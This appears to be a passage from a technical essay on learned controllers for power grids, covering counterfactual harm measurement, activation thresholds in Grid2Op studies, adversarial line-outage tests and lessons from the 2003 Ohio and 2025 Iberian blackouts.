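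Both baselines fail when doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if it receives no steering command. Spilling coffee in the car therefore never counts as a side effect, because the crash would have spilled it too. Likewise, if a grid is certain to black out unless someone intervenes, no action can count as harmful, however clumsy.

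It seems best to use both comparisons for a grid controller. Never acting is the right baseline for deciding whether to install the controller, while skipping one action is better for finding which decision went wrong.

### Eight futures from the same grid

*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) applies replay to a 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. Each episode begins with the loss of one or two lines. No further external outages occur, so protection devices cause any later disconnection.

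One experiment ran the same grid forward eight times from a chosen moment after the first outage, each time with a different first action. That action was to do nothing, redispatch generators or reconnect a line. After it, every run did nothing for the rest of the five steps, or 25 minutes. Demand and the original outage were the same in each run. Repeating this from 2,860 starting states gave 22,880 runs. As a check, a replay with no change reproduced the original run exactly.

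Liu and Tian then trained a neural network on these branches to predict what each action would lead to. Five steps ahead, its predicted line loadings were off by 3.7 percentage points on average. Given two redispatches with different effects, it identified the better one 81% of the time. When they blanked out the action in the network's input, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The network had therefore learned what actions do, not just which grids are in trouble.

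At every step, the controller uses the network to rank the available actions. It prefers actions with no predicted failure, then those with no predicted cascade, then those with the lowest peak loading. It carries out the top action and observes the result. For comparison, Liu and Tian ran a planner that ranks actions the same way but looks ahead with the simulator itself, so its predictions are perfect.

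They tested both on 90 episodes not used in training. With no control, 48 of these (53.3%) failed, meaning the simulator declared the game over.

| | Learned controller | Planner with perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rescued | 37 | 38 |
| Harmed | 0 | 0 |
| Survived either way | 42 | 42 |
| Failed either way | 11 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Episodes with a cascade (51.1% with no control) | 7.8% | 6.7% |
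| Actions per episode | 4.48 | 8.94 |
| Average steps survived | 8.91 | 9.00 |
| Average redispatch | 32 MW | 77 MW |

Counting all 48 episodes understates the learned controller's rescue rate, because five of them failed during the first outage, before any controller could act. The controller rescued 37 of the other 43.

Liu and Tian saw no harm in 42 episodes, but that is a small sample. If the true rate of harm is h and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in 42 episodes is (1 − h)⁴². This equals 5% when h is 6.9%, so at 95% confidence the data are consistent with any rate of harm up to about 7%. To bring that bound below 1%, Liu and Tian would need 299 harmless episodes in a row.

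"Harmed" here also means only that the whole grid failed, so an action that tripped a line or wasted money doesn't count. Judging by the averages, an episode lasted at most ten steps, or 50 minutes, so the count leaves out damage that appears later in the day. Because the baseline is a controller that never acts, the count also leaves out bad actions in episodes that would have failed anyway. Six episodes failed after the learned controller had a chance to act, and its choices may have contributed to some of those failures.

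The comparison with doing nothing may also overstate the controller's benefit. Doing nothing leaves disconnected lines out of service, and reconnections were decisive in the rescues that Liu and Tian describe in detail. In one, the controller reconnected two lines and then redispatched generators on a grid that would otherwise have lost four more lines and failed. A fixed rule that reconnects lines whenever possible might achieve many of the same rescues, and testing one would show how much the learned controller adds. The study also covers only one small grid, and its controller can't regroup substations, which accounts for most of the possible actions on a larger grid.

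### When acting and waiting come out the same

The planner with perfect simulation acted at almost every step (8.94 actions in an average of 9.00 steps). The learned controller acted at about half of its steps and failed in only one more episode than the planner.

Ties are probably the explanation. Neither controller penalizes acting, and the last criterion in their ranking is peak loading, so an action wins if it lowers the peak by any amount. Liu and Tian give an example in which a line is at 180% of its limit and the controller has eight options. Reconnecting one line brings the peak over the next five steps down to 87%. Doing nothing and all six redispatches give 176.2% to the one decimal place shown, yet doing nothing ranks fifth. Without the reconnection, the perfect planner would apparently have redispatched generators for a gain of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

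This is an inference from the published tables, which give the average number of actions but not the reason for each one. The learned controller wasn't selective in this example, although Liu and Tian present the lower count as evidence that it is. The network predicted peaks of 174.5% to 176.0% for the redispatches and 177.4% for doing nothing, and these differences were almost entirely prediction error. The controller would have redispatched too if the reconnection hadn't been available.

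Rates of harm and rescue don't measure such actions. A controller can act at every step of the 42 episodes that survive without control and still have a harm rate of zero. A planner with perfect simulation will almost certainly have a harm rate of zero, because doing nothing is one of its options and it can simulate 25 minutes ahead. Anyone who reports a harm rate should therefore also report the number of actions.

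Liu and Tian could easily test this explanation. When they train the network to rank redispatches, they already treat differences of up to 0.01 percentage points as ties. They could rerun the planner so that it does nothing whenever its best action is within that margin of waiting, and see how many of its 8.94 actions were ties. A tiny penalty for acting would also work.

### When nobody can run the day again

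On a real grid, the closest substitute for a replay is to run a model of the grid on recorded data. After the event, the operator knows the actual demand, wind and outages, and can simulate the same afternoon without the action. The model should first reproduce what happened with the action, as in Liu and Tian's check. If it can't, its estimate of what would have happened without the action deserves little trust. Even a model that passes may be wrong about a configuration the grid has never been in.

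Controllers act when the grid is in trouble, so comparing afternoons when the controller acted with afternoons when it didn't will make its interventions look more harmful than they are. Random assignment removes this bias. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes tests on AI agents in which a coin toss decides, at each eligible point, whether to intervene. The results give the average effect of intervening in different kinds of situation. A grid operator could hardly toss a coin when a line is at 130% of its rated capacity, but might do so at 92%, when acting and doing nothing both look safe.

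Random assignment still can't count the harmed cases. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out the tightest limits that such data allow. If the grid survives with probability p when the controller does nothing and q when it acts, the share of harmed cases lies between

max{0, p − q} and min{p, 1 − q}

Controllers A and B both have a p of 50% and a q of 80%, so the harmed share could be anything from 0 to 20%. No amount of this kind of data could distinguish them.

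Sorting the evenings into groups narrows the range. Suppose half of the evenings are calm and half are stormy. If the grid survives 90% of calm evenings without action and all of them with it, no calm evening can be harmed. If it survives 10% of stormy evenings without action and 60% with it, at most 10% of stormy evenings can be harmed. Over all 100 evenings, the maximum number harmed falls from 20 to 5, which rules out controller B.

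If the outcome is a quantity such as peak loading, an added assumption can replace the range with a single figure. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the harmed share as

Φ(−g / √(s₁² + s₀² − 2κs₁s₀))

where g is the average gain from acting, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without the action, and κ is the correlation between the two outcomes on the same day. Nobody can measure κ, because nobody sees both outcomes. With g = 1 and both standard deviations at 2, the harmed share is 36% if κ is 0, 13% if it is 0.9 and 0.02% if it is 0.99. On a grid κ is probably high, since the same storm hits both versions of the day, but an engineer would have to know just how high. Li, Wu and Shi recommend trying a range of values and seeing whether the conclusion survives.

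Instead of measuring harm, an operator can control the rate of undesirable outcomes, which is visible. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this by adjusting, during operation, the weight of the penalty that Turner and colleagues place on departures from a baseline action, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of such outcomes. On a grid, that rate would include blackouts the controller did not cause, so a run of bad storms could raise the penalty and make the controller slower to act while the storms last.

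## Do grid controllers do better when they act less?

In most published tests, learned controllers keep the grid running longer when a fixed rule stops them from acting while it is lightly loaded. The effect is large, but much of it seems to come from weak policies. Some controllers have done better by acting earlier or more often.

The best evidence comes from experiments by van der Sar and colleagues, who varied the activation threshold, the line loading above which the learned policy takes over. They set the threshold separately for training and for use, so they could distinguish its effects in each.

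### One policy at four thresholds

They trained agents on the 14-substation grid with PPO, the algorithm that appears most often in their survey. Each agent could choose among 133 substation configurations, and a fixed rule reconnected lines when a simulation showed this would help. For each training threshold, they trained five agents from different random seeds for 100,000 decisions each. They tested the agents on four-week episodes held out from training. The table shows the average share of episodes the agents completed.

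| Threshold in training | Used at 0.8 | Used at 0.9 | Used at 0.95 | Used at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.0% | 56.8% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| 0.9 | 10.8% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% | 42.4% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| 0.99 | 2.4% | 32.0% | 73.8% | 92.6% |

The agents trained at 0.95 completed 1.8% of episodes when they could act at 80% loading or above, and 91.6% when they had to wait until loading reached 99%. An agent that always did nothing completed none.

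Within a row, the trained networks, episodes and reconnection rule stay the same and only the times when the policy may act change, so the row isolates the effect of acting less. Changing both thresholds together gives a similar rise, from 13.0% to 92.6%, but some of that rise could be due to better training.

Even within a row, the lower thresholds put the agents trained at 0.95 in unfamiliar states, which probably explains part of the fall to 1.8%. Unfamiliarity can't explain all of it, because the agents trained at 0.8 had practised at those loadings and still completed only 13.0% of episodes with the threshold at 0.8, against 64.6% with it at 0.95. The rise from 78.6% to 91.6% in the third row is cleaner evidence, because a higher threshold confines those agents to loadings they had trained on.

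A higher threshold also makes the policy act later, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of acting later from that of acting less. A further test could make the policy do nothing at randomly chosen steps, regardless of the loading, and check whether survival still improved.

At the lowest threshold, the agents trained at 0.95 did slightly worse than doing nothing. They survived 19.05% of the steps on average, or 5.3 days out of 28, while the do-nothing agent lasted 5.9 days. They used 64 different substation configurations along the way. With the threshold at 0.99, the same agents used 17 configurations and lasted 26.8 days. (The study doesn't report the number of actions per episode, so the number of distinct configurations is the nearest available measure of activity.)

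The agents trained at 0.8 still didn't catch up when Van der Sar and colleagues repeated the training with equal computing time for every threshold. They did this to check whether those agents had needed more training, since an agent with a low threshold has to decide more often and so uses up its 100,000 decisions in less simulated time.

The tables give averages without their spread, and another result in the study suggests that these averages may be noisy. A set of agents completed 81.4% of episodes with the reconnection rule and 64.6% without it, but by the end of training, agents on this grid were using the rule less than once in 200 episodes. Such rare use could hardly explain a 17-point gap, so something else probably contributed. Any single difference of this size is therefore weak evidence, including the 13 points between 0.95 and 0.99.

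The study tests eight sets of agents, four of them trained against an opponent, each with and without an opponent. In 14 of the 16 series, the share of steps survived rises with every increase in the threshold. The two exceptions are the agents trained without an opponent at thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, which survive longest at 0.95.

### With an opponent

When an opponent disconnects lines, no agent completes an episode at any threshold, and average survival stays below 10% of the steps. The agents trained against the opponent at a threshold of 0.95 survive 2.7% of the steps when used at 0.8, 4.7% at 0.9, 5.7% at 0.95 and 6.5% at 0.99. The best PPO agents, trained and used at 0.99, survive 7.0% of the steps, or about 47 hours, compared with 13 hours for doing nothing.

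Van der Sar and colleagues find that acting early is a disadvantage when an opponent attacks the grid, although they raise the possibility that it could help the controller prepare for the next attack. But their agents all lose the grid within a few days on average, so the result provides little evidence about controllers that could cope with attacks. The opponent may also be too harsh. Van der Sar and colleagues point to earlier work in which disabling certain lines left the network almost inoperable, and they suggest repeating the experiments with a more balanced opponent.

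Much of the agents' lead over doing nothing comes from the fixed reconnection rule. Without it, the agents trained against the opponent at 0.95 survive 2.5% of the steps instead of 5.7%. The do-nothing agent, which never reconnects anything, survives 1.9%.

Van der Sar and colleagues expect thresholds above 1 to do worse, because lines could disconnect before the agent acts, but their results tables stop at 0.99. Survival rises almost to the edge of the tested range, and the experiments don't show where it begins to fall.

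### The thresholds that designers choose

In their survey, van der Sar and colleagues also list the activation thresholds of 24 published controllers, 12 from competition entries and 12 from research papers. They report a range of 0.6 to 1.0, with a mean of about 0.93 and a median of 0.95. The mean for the competition entries alone is 0.92.

Thresholds in the competitions have risen. The top two entries of 2019 used 0.6 and 0.885, and two leading entries in the first competition of 2020 used 0.9 and 0.8. All eight entries listed from the main 2020 competition onwards used between 0.95 and 1.0.

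The list shows that people who build successful controllers have settled on waiting until a line is nearly full, but it doesn't show that waiting is why the controllers succeeded. It includes only top-three entries, so there are no unsuccessful ones to compare them with. One of the top two entries in 2019 also had the lowest threshold on the list. Some teams built on earlier teams' code, so their choices are less independent than they look.

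Grid size also complicates the trend, because the later competitions used the larger grids. The median threshold is 0.95 on grids with 14 or 36 substations and 0.98 on grids with 118. The thresholds aren't all comparable either, because some apply to forecast loadings. A forecast threshold of 1.0 can trigger an action while every line is still below its limit.

Several teams trained with a lower threshold than they used in the competition. The runner-up in one track of the main 2020 competition trained its final policy at 0.9 and used it at 0.999. A lower threshold gives the learner more decisions per simulated week, which speeds up training. The PPO results suggest that a small gap between the two thresholds does little harm, but a large one can hurt performance. When used at 0.99, agents trained at 0.95 do almost as well as agents trained at 0.99, while those trained at 0.8 complete only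 60.6% of episodes.

### A controller that starts at 85%

The main counter-example is the controller in *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024), which starts acting earlier than its predecessor and does better. It is built around "target topologies", arrangements of the whole grid that have proved stable. Most learned controllers evaluate one substation at a time, so they can make a series of changes that each help for a few minutes but leave the grid fragile.

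The targets are the 500 arrangements in which an expert program, run through many scenarios, spent the most steps without needing to act. When the highest line loading is between 85% and 95%, the controller simulates changing to each target and looks for one that would bring the loading below 85%. It then makes the changes one substation at a time. Starting at 85% gives it time to reach a target that requires several steps. Above 95%, an older learned policy takes over and picks single-substation actions.

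Lehna and colleagues tested the controller in 52 one-week scenarios on a 118-substation grid and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. Their comparison includes the older policy at its usual threshold and a version retrained to start at 85%.

| Controller | Mean competition score | Median steps survived, out of 2,016 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 383 |
| Older policy, starting at 95% | 37.1 | 1,160 |
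| Older policy, retrained to start at 85% | 33.1 | 968 |
| Target topologies from 85%, older policy from 95% | 41.3 | 1,436 |

The survival figures are medians across scenarios, although van der Sar and colleagues' survey calls them means.

Starting earlier lowered the score by four points when the controller used the same kind of action, which agrees with the PPO experiments, but raised it by four points when the controller used target topologies. A low threshold can therefore help if the controller has better actions available.

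However, the retrained policy is an imperfect test of acting early. Lehna and colleagues describe a single threshold that sets both the loading at which the policy starts acting and the loading an action must achieve in simulation. If they lowered both to 85%, the retrained policy would reject an action that leaves the highest loading at 90%, which the original would accept. Some of its lower score may come from rejecting useful actions in emergencies, so acting early could account for less than the full four-point drop.

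Most of the 50 target arrangements that the controller used most often differ from the standard arrangement at only one or two substations, and the largest difference is four. Some of the benefit may therefore come from choosing stable arrangements and checking them in simulation, rather than from starting early enough to make a long sequence of changes.

### Idle rules on larger grids

Marchesini and colleagues tested an idle rule in their benchmark, RL2Grid. The controller does nothing while every line is loaded below 95% of its capacity. Under a second rule, the controller uses those periods to restore the grid's original topology, one substation at a time, and then does nothing. The table gives the average share of a month that PPO agents kept the grid running when they had 50 topology actions to choose from.

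| Grid | No rule | Idle rule | Restoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, with maintenance and an opponent | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with maintenance, an opponent and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The idle rule also helped the two other algorithms they tested, DQN and SAC, on all four grids. DQN gained the most, rising from 0.07 to 0.86 on the smallest grid. But the agents had the rule during training as well as in use, so these gains don't isolate the effect of acting less the way van der Sar and colleagues' rows do. The rule may have helped mostly by making the task easier to learn.

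The restoring rule acts more than the idle rule during quiet periods, yet it gave better results with all three algorithms on the three larger grids. On the smallest grid, it gave worse results with all three. So acting while nothing is wrong can help on a larger grid, provided that a fixed rule chooses the action and the action returns the grid to a familiar arrangement. This suggests that the benefit comes from restricting the learned policy, and that the controller as a whole needn't always act less.

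None of these controllers is close to running a large grid unaided. Even with the better rule, PPO keeps the 36-substation grid going for less than nine days of the month.

A newer controller also does nothing until the highest line loading reaches a threshold, but puts more work into choosing the action after that. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control in Power Grids*, trained a neural network to predict the highest line loading that would follow each action. The controller keeps only the actions with the lowest predictions, for example 512 out of 73,357 on the largest grid. It then multiplies the learned policy's preference for each remaining action by

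exp(−β × predicted loading / τ)

where β and τ are positive numbers that determine how strongly the prediction counts. A distribution of this exponential form is called a Gibbs distribution, which gives the method its name.

On the 14-substation grid, this controller lasted all 2,017 steps of a one-week episode on average, while PPO without the predictions lasted 1,679. On 36 substations, it lasted 1,774 steps and PPO lasted 1,391. On 118 substations, it lasted 435 and PPO lasted 113. The choice of action therefore still matters a great deal when a rule makes the controller do nothing most of the time.

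A version of LJNAgent, the winner of the 2023 competition, did better still on the largest grid, with 718 steps. Dogoulis and Cordy attribute part of the gap to their limit of one topology action per step, when the grid's rules allow several. The opponent can disconnect up to three lines in one step, so a controller that makes only one change may fall behind.

The study doesn't compare different thresholds or state the value it used, and it has only five test episodes per grid. It also has no do-nothing baseline to compare with PPO, which lasted less than ten hours on the largest grid. On Lehna and colleagues' 118-substation grid, the do-nothing agent had a median survival of 229 steps over all runs, or 19 hours. The two grids and their opponents differ, so the comparison is loose, but PPO may well have done worse than a do-nothing agent would have.

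### Weak policies gain most from silence

A perfect policy would never do worse if allowed to act more often, because it could still leave the grid alone whenever waiting was best. The difference between 1.8% and 91.6% in the PPO experiment therefore measures how badly those agents choose when a grid is lightly loaded. It can't be taken as a general rule about how much a controller should act.

The best threshold for acting depends on how good the policy is. Suppose a weak policy makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 decisions. With a low threshold, it makes 500 decisions a month and gets through 61% of months without a fatal mistake. With a higher threshold, it makes 100 decisions a month and gets through 90%. If the higher threshold also causes a blackout in 2% of months because the controller acts too late, the weak policy still completes 89% of months. But a policy that makes a fatal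 mistake only once in 100,000 decisions would complete 97.9% of months with the higher threshold, down from 99.5% with the low one.

The results broadly fit this picture. Van der Sar and colleagues also tested a greedy agent, which simulates every available action and takes the one that leaves the lowest peak loading. Without an opponent, it completed every episode with a threshold of 0.95, so waiting until 0.99 couldn't have improved its completion rate. PPO agents that observed only the line loadings completed 92.8% of episodes at 0.95, about as many as the original agents completed at 0.99. Choosing better inputs therefore brought roughly the same gain as raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99.

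They then combined their best settings in a "Rainbow" agent. Without an opponent, it completed 94.0% of episodes with a threshold of 0.99 and 96.3% when they trained and tested it at 0.95, so the higher threshold no longer had an advantage. With an opponent, even the Rainbow agent was weak, but it still did better at 0.99, surviving 8.6% of steps compared with 7.7% at 0.95.

In Liu and Tian's study, a planner that could simulate the future perfectly also acted about twice as often as their learned controller and failed slightly less often. The most useful missing experiment would be to run the greedy agent at 0.8. If it still completed every episode, the problem with early action would lie in the PPO policies. If it failed, early switching would be risky even for a controller that checks each action first, perhaps because the greedy agent looks only one step ahead.

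### Tuning, and what survival leaves out

Some of the best scores are probably a little too high. Van der Sar and colleagues chose the Rainbow agent's settings by their results on the validation episodes, then evaluated the finished agent on the same episodes, so the optimizer's curse applies to its scores. It also applies to the choice of 0.99 as the best of four thresholds, but the pattern recurs in nearly every series, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Lehna and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their thresholds on the training scenarios and testing on separate ones from RTE.

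A more serious limitation is that most of these comparisons score a controller by how long the grid stays up. Waiting until a line's loading reaches 0.99 of its limit carries little penalty in Grid2Op, because protection doesn't disconnect a line at that loading. Operators of a real grid have to allow for measurement errors and for the N-1 standard, which can make a line a concern well below its limit.

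A different threshold can also look better when judged by time spent overloaded. For the Rainbow agent without an opponent, 0.013% of steps had an overload at a threshold of 0.99, compared with 0.003% at 0.95. That is roughly one overloaded step per four-week episode at 0.99 and one every four episodes at 0.95. Both amounts are small, but an operator concerned about the condition of the lines might prefer 0.95.

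Survival can also understate the benefits of acting less, because it doesn't measure breaker wear or how easily operators can follow the grid. A fairer test would report the number of switching operations at each threshold and how often the grid would have survived the loss of any one line. Van der Sar and colleagues' threshold tables include neither figure.

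## When is doing nothing the harmful choice?

Doing nothing is harmful when an available action would have prevented a failure. Such cases are easy to find in a simulator. Liu and Tian's learned controller, for example, rescued most of the episodes that failed without intervention. A controller biased toward waiting will miss some of these chances. It may check the wrong quantity, start too late, work from bad data, or have been trained on too few emergencies.

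### Safe until the next failure

Two identical lines run side by side, each at 60% of its limit. If one fails, the other has to carry the power of both, which is 120% of its limit. A controller that activates its learned policy only when a line's present loading reaches 95% would do nothing about this danger before the failure. For the policy to activate in time, the designer would have to lower the threshold to 50%, and the policy would then run almost all the time.

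De Jong and colleagues built two rule-based experts, one of which, the N-1 agent, tests for such failures. Once a line's loading reaches 97%, the agent simulates every action and keeps those that leave all lines below their limits. It then simulates each of these again with one line missing, for every line on a list, and picks the action with the lowest peak loading in its worst case. If no action passes, it uses the method of the other expert, the greedy agent, which only minimises the peak loading.

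De Jong and colleagues compared a greedy agent with an N-1 agent on a 14-substation grid where an opponent disconnected a random line twice a day for four hours. The greedy agent completed 81.8% of days and the N-1 agent 92.4%, while an agent that did nothing completed 46.6%. The N-1 agent handed control to the greedy one during outages, so its advantage must have come from its actions while every line was in service, which left the grid in arrangements that could better survive a loss. When no outages occurred, the two agents performed almost equally.

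The test favours the N-1 agent somewhat. The opponent chose from only six lines, all of them on the agent's list, and kept a line out of service for a third of every day. Real lines fail far less often, so preparing for a failure would help less often.

The N-1 agent misses the same risks as the greedy agent because it also does nothing until a line reaches 97%. With two lines at 60%, it would wait like any other threshold controller. An earlier trigger is computationally feasible because the controller only needs to simulate waiting with each line missing in turn, which takes at most 20 simulations on this grid. The N-1 agent, which tests every action this way, took 4.7 seconds per decision, compared with 0.7 seconds for the greedy agent.

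However, the greedy agent could hardly run this grid with certain lines missing, so de Jong and colleagues left those lines off the N-1 list. A trigger that included them would stay on all day. A better trigger would respond only to failures that the grid could survive after some action but not after waiting.

### A remedy that takes one step too long

Suppose relieving a line takes changes at two substations, but the rules allow changes at only one per five-minute step. The first change alone barely helps. The controller acts only when present loading exceeds 97%.

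| Time | Line loading | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 96% | The controller does nothing, because 96% is below the threshold |
| 14:05 | 105% | The controller regroups the first substation |
| 14:10 | 104% | Protection disconnects the line before the controller can regroup the second |

This timeline uses the stricter of the two ways to count overloaded steps, in which the line disconnects at the second overloaded reading. Under the more lenient count, the line stays in service until 14:15, and the second regrouping brings its load down to 88% just in time. A three-step remedy would fail under either count.

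The failed attempt may leave the grid worse off than waiting would have, because the first regrouping was half of a plan for a line that is now out of service. Under the 2020 competition rules, the controller can't undo that regrouping for 15 minutes.

If the forecast had contained the rise to 105%, a threshold on forecast loading would have started the same remedy at 14:00 and finished it at 14:10 under either count. An engineer can check for this problem by searching the logs for power lines that disconnected one or two steps after the controller's first action. If there are many, the controller is probably choosing the right actions but starting them too late.

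### Learning to be passive

A learner can also become passive because its training data contain so few examples that call for action. If "do nothing" is the right answer in 97 of 100 examples, a network that always gives that answer is 97% accurate but fails in every case where action is needed.

A network trained for accuracy will act only when it estimates that an action is more likely than not to be needed. That treats a missed action as no worse than a needless one. Let P be the probability that the grid needs an action, c the cost of a needless action and M the cost of a missed one. Acting is cheaper on average when

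P > c / (c + M)

Suppose a needless action does 1 unit of harm, a missed action does 100, and a needed action does none. The controller should then act whenever the probability that action is needed is above about 1%. At 30%, waiting does 30 units of harm on average and acting does 0.7, yet a network that maximizes accuracy waits because waiting is correct 70% of the time.

Having many similar actions makes this worse. Suppose a network gives "do nothing" a probability of 40% and divides the other 60% equally among five regroupings that would all work. Each regrouping gets 12%, so a controller that picks the most probable action does nothing, even though the total probability of acting is 60%.

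Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop. Nearly all of the learner's experience comes from quiet steps, so nearly all updates to its neural network adjust the estimated value of doing nothing in easy states. Those updates also disturb the estimates for rare actions, because all the estimates share the same weights. If the estimates for rare actions become low, the learner tries those actions less and gets even less data about them. A large penalty for acting can start the same loop.

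*Alleviating imbalanced problems of reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses both kinds of imbalance with a method called Balance DQN. It sorts training scenarios by difficulty so that hard ones get their share of the training. It also gives common and rare actions separate branches of the network and chooses an action in stages, which keeps updates for one group from distorting the values of the other. The method did well in tests on grids with 14 and 36 substations, but these tests measured general performance and are only indirect evidence about learners that stop acting altogether.

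A simpler fix is to repeat the rare examples that call for action until they make up half of the training set. The network's output is then higher than the true probability that action is needed. If 3% of real steps need an action, an output of 50% corresponds to a true probability of 3%. Acting above 50% therefore amounts to assuming that a missed action does about 32 times as much harm as a needless one. A designer who prefers a different ratio should move the cutoff.

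Removing the quiet examples from the training data doesn't guarantee that the controller will act, either. The network that de Jong and colleagues trained without them still collapsed at first to predicting no switches.

Overall accuracy hides a controller's failure to act when action is needed. A better test is to run the controller on simulated states where waiting leads to a blackout within the hour and some action prevents it, then count how often it proposes any action.

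### An attacker who knows the threshold

An attacker who knows a controller's threshold can predict when it will do nothing. If the threshold is 95%, the attacker could wait until the busiest line is at 94%, when the controller has made no preparations, and then disconnect the line whose loss does the most damage. If this pushes a neighbouring line above twice its limit, protection disconnects that line immediately, before the controller can act. An attacker might also cause the controller to regroup a substation, then strike during the waiting time that follows.

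These attacks follow from the rules of the simulator. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested a related attack in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could disconnect at most one line every 50 steps, and tested it against controllers that had won L2RPN competitions. In most runs, a single attack caused a blackout.

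One winner normally survived all 864 steps of a three-day scenario. It lasted 104 steps when an attacker disconnected lines at random and 7 when the trained attacker chose them. Another winner fell from 738 steps to 55 under random attacks and 35 under trained ones, so most of the damage came from losing lines at all rather than which lines they were. Keeping a controller's code secret wouldn't have helped much, because an attacker trained only against the second winner cut a different team's controller from 451 steps to 98.

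Pan and colleagues then retrained the second winner while the attacker was active. Its survival under trained attacks rose from 46 steps to 333, and it completed every scenario that had no attacks. The experiment doesn't show how much the activation threshold contributed to the original weakness, because every version of the controller kept its own rules for when to act. Testing the same controller with and without an N-1 trigger would help measure that contribution.

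Randomizing the threshold at each step would make the quiet periods harder to predict, but the grid would be just as unprepared during them. An operator could check whether outages occur unusually often just below the threshold, though hot afternoons could produce the same pattern, since high demand loads the lines and heat makes them sag.

### When the reading is wrong

A threshold applies to the reported loading, which may differ from the actual loading. If a sensor reads 5% low, a 97% threshold triggers only when the line is actually at 102%, and the 99% threshold that did best in simulation triggers only at 104%.

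Missing readings can be worse. If the software replaces a line's missing reading with zero, that line can no longer trigger the threshold, however hot it gets. A reading frozen at 91% has the same effect and looks more plausible.

Some measurement errors are easy to detect. The power flowing into a substation has to match the power flowing out, so a wrong reading on one line usually makes the measured totals disagree. A loading reading that stays identical to the last decimal for half an hour is almost certainly frozen. A controller that only compares the highest line loading with a threshold makes neither check.

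On 14 August 2003, a large blackout hit the northeastern United States and Ontario. The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) oversaw reliability in the area where the trouble began. According to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, MISO was using data that weren't live, so it didn't detect that the grid of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, could no longer withstand the loss of one more component.

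### Ohio, 14 August 2003

No learned controller was at fault in this blackout or in the one that hit Spain and Portugal in 2025. The two events show only that both acting and failing to act can contribute to a blackout.

Just before 15:05, FirstEnergy's grid could have survived the loss of any one of more than 800 components. It then lost a major line, Harding–Chamberlin, which had touched a tree. Every other line stayed within its normal limit, so a controller set to act only when a line exceeded that limit would have done nothing. Industry rules gave the operators 30 minutes to prepare the grid for another loss. They did not, and a second major line hit a tree 27 minutes after the first.

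This time four other lines rose above their normal limits. A third major line failed at 15:41, also because of a tree, and smaller lines began to fail one after another. At 16:05:57 the Sammis–Star line disconnected at about 120% of its rating, and the cascade spread beyond Ohio. A controller with a loading threshold would have missed the first warning, but with working data and five-minute steps it would still have had six or seven turns to act between the second loss and the Sammis–Star disconnection.

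FirstEnergy's operators lost most of that time because their alarm system had failed without their noticing. Their computers were still sending accurate live data to neighbouring control rooms, and customers and neighbours phoned in to report trouble. The operators rarely passed these clues on to each other. They didn't believe until 15:42 that the lines their neighbours had reported lost were really out.

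In the remaining 24 minutes, nobody declared an emergency or started load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Ignorance can't explain this, because by about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. The Task Force calculated that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron, 22% of the area's demand, would have brought the Sammis–Star line down from 120% to 101% of its rating and could have averted the blackout. Changing the output of power stations would not have been enough on its own, and the amount of load to shed grew quickly as more lines failed.

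It is less clear whether the operators could have cut off customers in time. FirstEnergy had written procedures for doing so, but it could operate few of the breakers involved remotely and had no automatic scheme. Its failure to install more remote controls or an automatic scheme years earlier may have left the operators without the remedy they needed that afternoon.

The same can happen to a learned controller if its designer leaves the emergency measure off the action list. None of the actions on the grid that Li and colleagues describe cuts off customers. In a situation like Ohio's, a controller limited to those actions would have to rely on regrouping, which might not be enough.

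### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with a voltage problem, and thresholds on line loading don't measure voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate the blackout. Two engineers from unaffected grid operators led the panel, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*.

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Voltage rises when equipment produces reactive power and falls when equipment absorbs it. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it. Reducing the load on lines can therefore raise the voltage.

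The grid oscillated from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol. They cut exports to France and reconnected lines inside Spain (ten, according to Bialek). Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. The operators also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations.

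ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) says the measures successfully damped the oscillations but naturally led to higher voltage, which stayed within the operating range. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says the measures made the high-voltage problem worse. The research institute EPRI doubts that they worked well even against the oscillations, since several episodes followed one another and the estimated damping was close to zero.

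The investigation establishes that the measures contributed to the conditions in which the blackout began. To call them a harmful intervention, someone would also have to show that the grid would have stayed up without them, and an oscillating grid might have failed in another way.

By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, but it then rose again, and the equipment that should have held it down mostly didn't respond. The final report, as UKERC quotes it, identifies the key phenomenon as "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system".

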